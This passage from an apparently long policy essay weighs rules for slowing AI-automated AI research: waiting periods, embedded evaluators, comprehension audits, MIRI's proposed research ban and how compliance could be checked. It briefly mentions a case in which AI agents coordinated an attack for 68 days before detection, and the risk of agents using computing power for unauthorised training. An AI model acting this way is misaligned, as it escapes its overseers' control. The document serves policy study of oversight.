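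Sixty days may not be enough time to find a serious fault. In the Hugging Face case, 68 days passed between the agents' first messages to each other and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack. A 90-day wait would have covered this period, while a 14-day wait would have ended before the July attack began. But people looking for faults in a model that isn't yet doing research might find them sooner.

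The wait would also slow the loop. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new generation. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

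Lifland, who works on that project, gives similar figures. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses come from the same family of models, so his figures aren't independent confirmation. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

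Amodei has said that pacing should provide an extra year or two, which is far longer than 126 days. If safety work halves both failure rates every two years, as in the earlier examples, a 126-day delay would cut each by about 11% and lower the overall risk with 5% experts from 46% to about 42%. That is slightly better than the 43% from keeping a method secret for four months, because the delay would help experts as well as outsiders.

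Even this depends on companies being unable to get around the rule. A developer could upgrade its model in ten small steps and claim that none was significant. Lifland's figures are based on the assumption, which he calls generous, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. An outside agency should also decide what counts as exempt safety work, since a company in a race has a strong incentive to label other work as safety research.

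### Evaluators inside the company

A waiting period would work only if someone could see which model was doing which job. Amodei therefore also wants the law to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with roughly the access of an employee. They would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate and check that the measures operate as the company describes. Scher points to a precedent in nuclear power, where American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978.

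Under voluntary access, companies have withheld some things to protect their intellectual property, and making access compulsory could fix this. But compulsory access won't help much if a bad finding has no consequences. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's release and also its training or use inside the company. Lifland expects many contested judgement calls but still prefers this to trusting the companies' judgement. Zvi worries that a company could meet the accompanying requirement for risk reports only formally. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

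These rules would cover frontier companies, so they would mainly lower f_E. A small group that builds on an open-weight model would have no evaluator present. Extending the rule to every such group would take far more evaluators than exist, so f_L would fall only if small developers copied the practices that evaluators had helped improve.

### Checking that people still understand the research

An evaluator can read a company's code and still not know whether anyone there understands it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements suggesting that some staff no longer understand the code. One OpenAI researcher wrote that people were reading the code a generation or so ago, but that he and his colleagues now have to ask one copy of the model to interpret another's output. The paper also found that in leading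 open-source AI projects, the volume of code had risen while human reviewers commented less per line.

One proposal is a kind of oral examination. An independent auditor picks a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. As a group, they must thoroughly understand its design, what the code does and how they made it, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably.

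If a team can't explain a piece of its work, it must stop working on that piece and hold any release that depends on it until it can. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that makes such understanding a condition for continuing.

The audit would slow the loop to a speed people can follow. This is close to what Amodei wants from a waiting period, but without an arbitrary number of days. If nobody understands 10% of a company's projects, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but if the figure is 1%, the chance is only 18%. So the audits would probably reveal a general loss of understanding, but could easily miss the one change that matters unless auditors deliberately choose the riskiest work. Even someone who understands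 a training method perfectly can be wrong about what it will teach the model.

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues also recommended that developers understand the safety-critical details of training and testing by the time AI automates most research. They define that point as when losing its AI agents would hurt a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. They also want companies to be able to detect agents that use computing power for unauthorised work, such as training runs nobody asked for.

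It is hard to say how close any company is to that point. Sarma and colleagues, in an October 2026 paper for RAND, look for policies that would work whether self-improvement is fast or slow, and find that basic information is missing. Companies do not systematically report how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Reporting those three numbers to a government agency would be a light burden compared with the other rules here, and regulators could hardly set a sensible waiting period or computing limit without them.

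### Banning the research for everyone

MIRI's draft goes much further than any of these rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways of training across scattered computers, since both would make the computing limits easier to evade. Member states could permit some of this work under monitoring but would have to prohibit the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted.

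Unlike a restriction on methods, the ban would also apply to experts. Scher's informal and admittedly speculative guess is that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If experts and outsiders each made only a tenth of their usual attempts, the overall risk with 5% experts would be about 6%. If secrecy also made each remaining attempt twice as likely to fail, the risk would be about 11%, still well below the 19% under a perfect restriction on methods. However, these figures cover a single period, and a secret project can continue beyond it.

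How well governments could enforce the ban depends on what kind of project they are looking for.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. For companies that governments know about, he favours software that reviews their code and monitors what their AI systems are working on, passing only suspicious cases to a human. For hidden projects, he relies mostly on informers and intelligence services. Whistleblowers could get rewards, as they do from the American financial regulator, which has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The number of people to watch is manageable for now. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could advance frontier AI.

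Verification is weakest for small experiments. Scher cites an earlier analysis which found that about half of the innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power to develop. Nobody knows how to find every cluster of that size, and owning one would be legal under the draft's 16-chip limit, so a researcher could use one for forbidden work without breaking the hardware rules.

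Such a researcher would still have trouble using the result. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes more chips and is easier to detect. Inspectors could also examine the code of every large training run in a monitored data centre and stop any that used an unfamiliar method. A secret project would then need a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem of all. Detecting a secret project will get harder once AI can do the research by itself, because the project would then need chips but no scientists who might talk.

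### Objections

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised Anthropic's hidden limit, now works at OpenAI. In a personal essay for Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself, which he thinks has never happened. He would support laws against handing control of AI development to AI. He opposes banning weak recursion, which he considers the normal way technology advances, and he reads METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence of weak recursion only.

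The distinction is useful for deciding what to ban outright, but it doesn't settle how fast weak recursion should go. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress can keep accelerating while people still choose every project, as long as AI makes them productive enough. Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI advance faster than ever over the next year or so and make the best systems considerably more dangerous. In response, he wants embedded evaluators, incident reports and audits. A waiting period would go further by also stopping people from using a new model in ordinary, supervised research.

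Ball's argument about safety research is stronger. Every frontier company relies on AI to monitor other AI and to study how models work, so a broad ban on using AI to build AI could make development more dangerous. Exempting safety work would solve part of this problem. But Ball also points out that research into how models work can make them more capable, so a generous exemption would allow some of the work that the rule is meant to delay.

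MIRI's research ban would burden science much more. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about 14 for each technical employee of the leading companies, and many would have to ask whether their work was legal. The draft concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Scher warns that governments could use the same monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A waiting period or an audit inside a few companies carries much less of that risk.

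Others think that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would shape the regulations and then shut others out. He adds that Amodei doesn't say who would oversee the regulators. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already called the September version of Amodei's plan a moat. This objection is stronger against requirements for audits and evaluators, which favour incumbents because they cost a newcomer nearly as much as a large company, than against a waiting period. Waiting mostly burdens the developer with the best model, since followers have nothing comparable to hold back.

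Some critics find Amodei's plan far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that no country could manage this alone.

Countries that don't join are a problem for all these rules, but less so for the mild ones. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a 60-day waiting period delayed American companies by 126 days, they would lose between a third and 70% of that lead. The real loss might be smaller, because companies that copy from the leaders would have less to copy. MIRI's team estimates that a complete American halt would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and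 that a halt by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

Its answer is to deny AI chips to countries that stay out, then to impose sanctions, and as a last resort to disrupt their projects by other means. Chip controls are the most practical of these measures because so few companies can make the chips. They would be most effective against countries that have fallen behind in methods, since those countries would need the most chips to catch up. A country that can already make its own chips, as China has begun to do, would be least affected.
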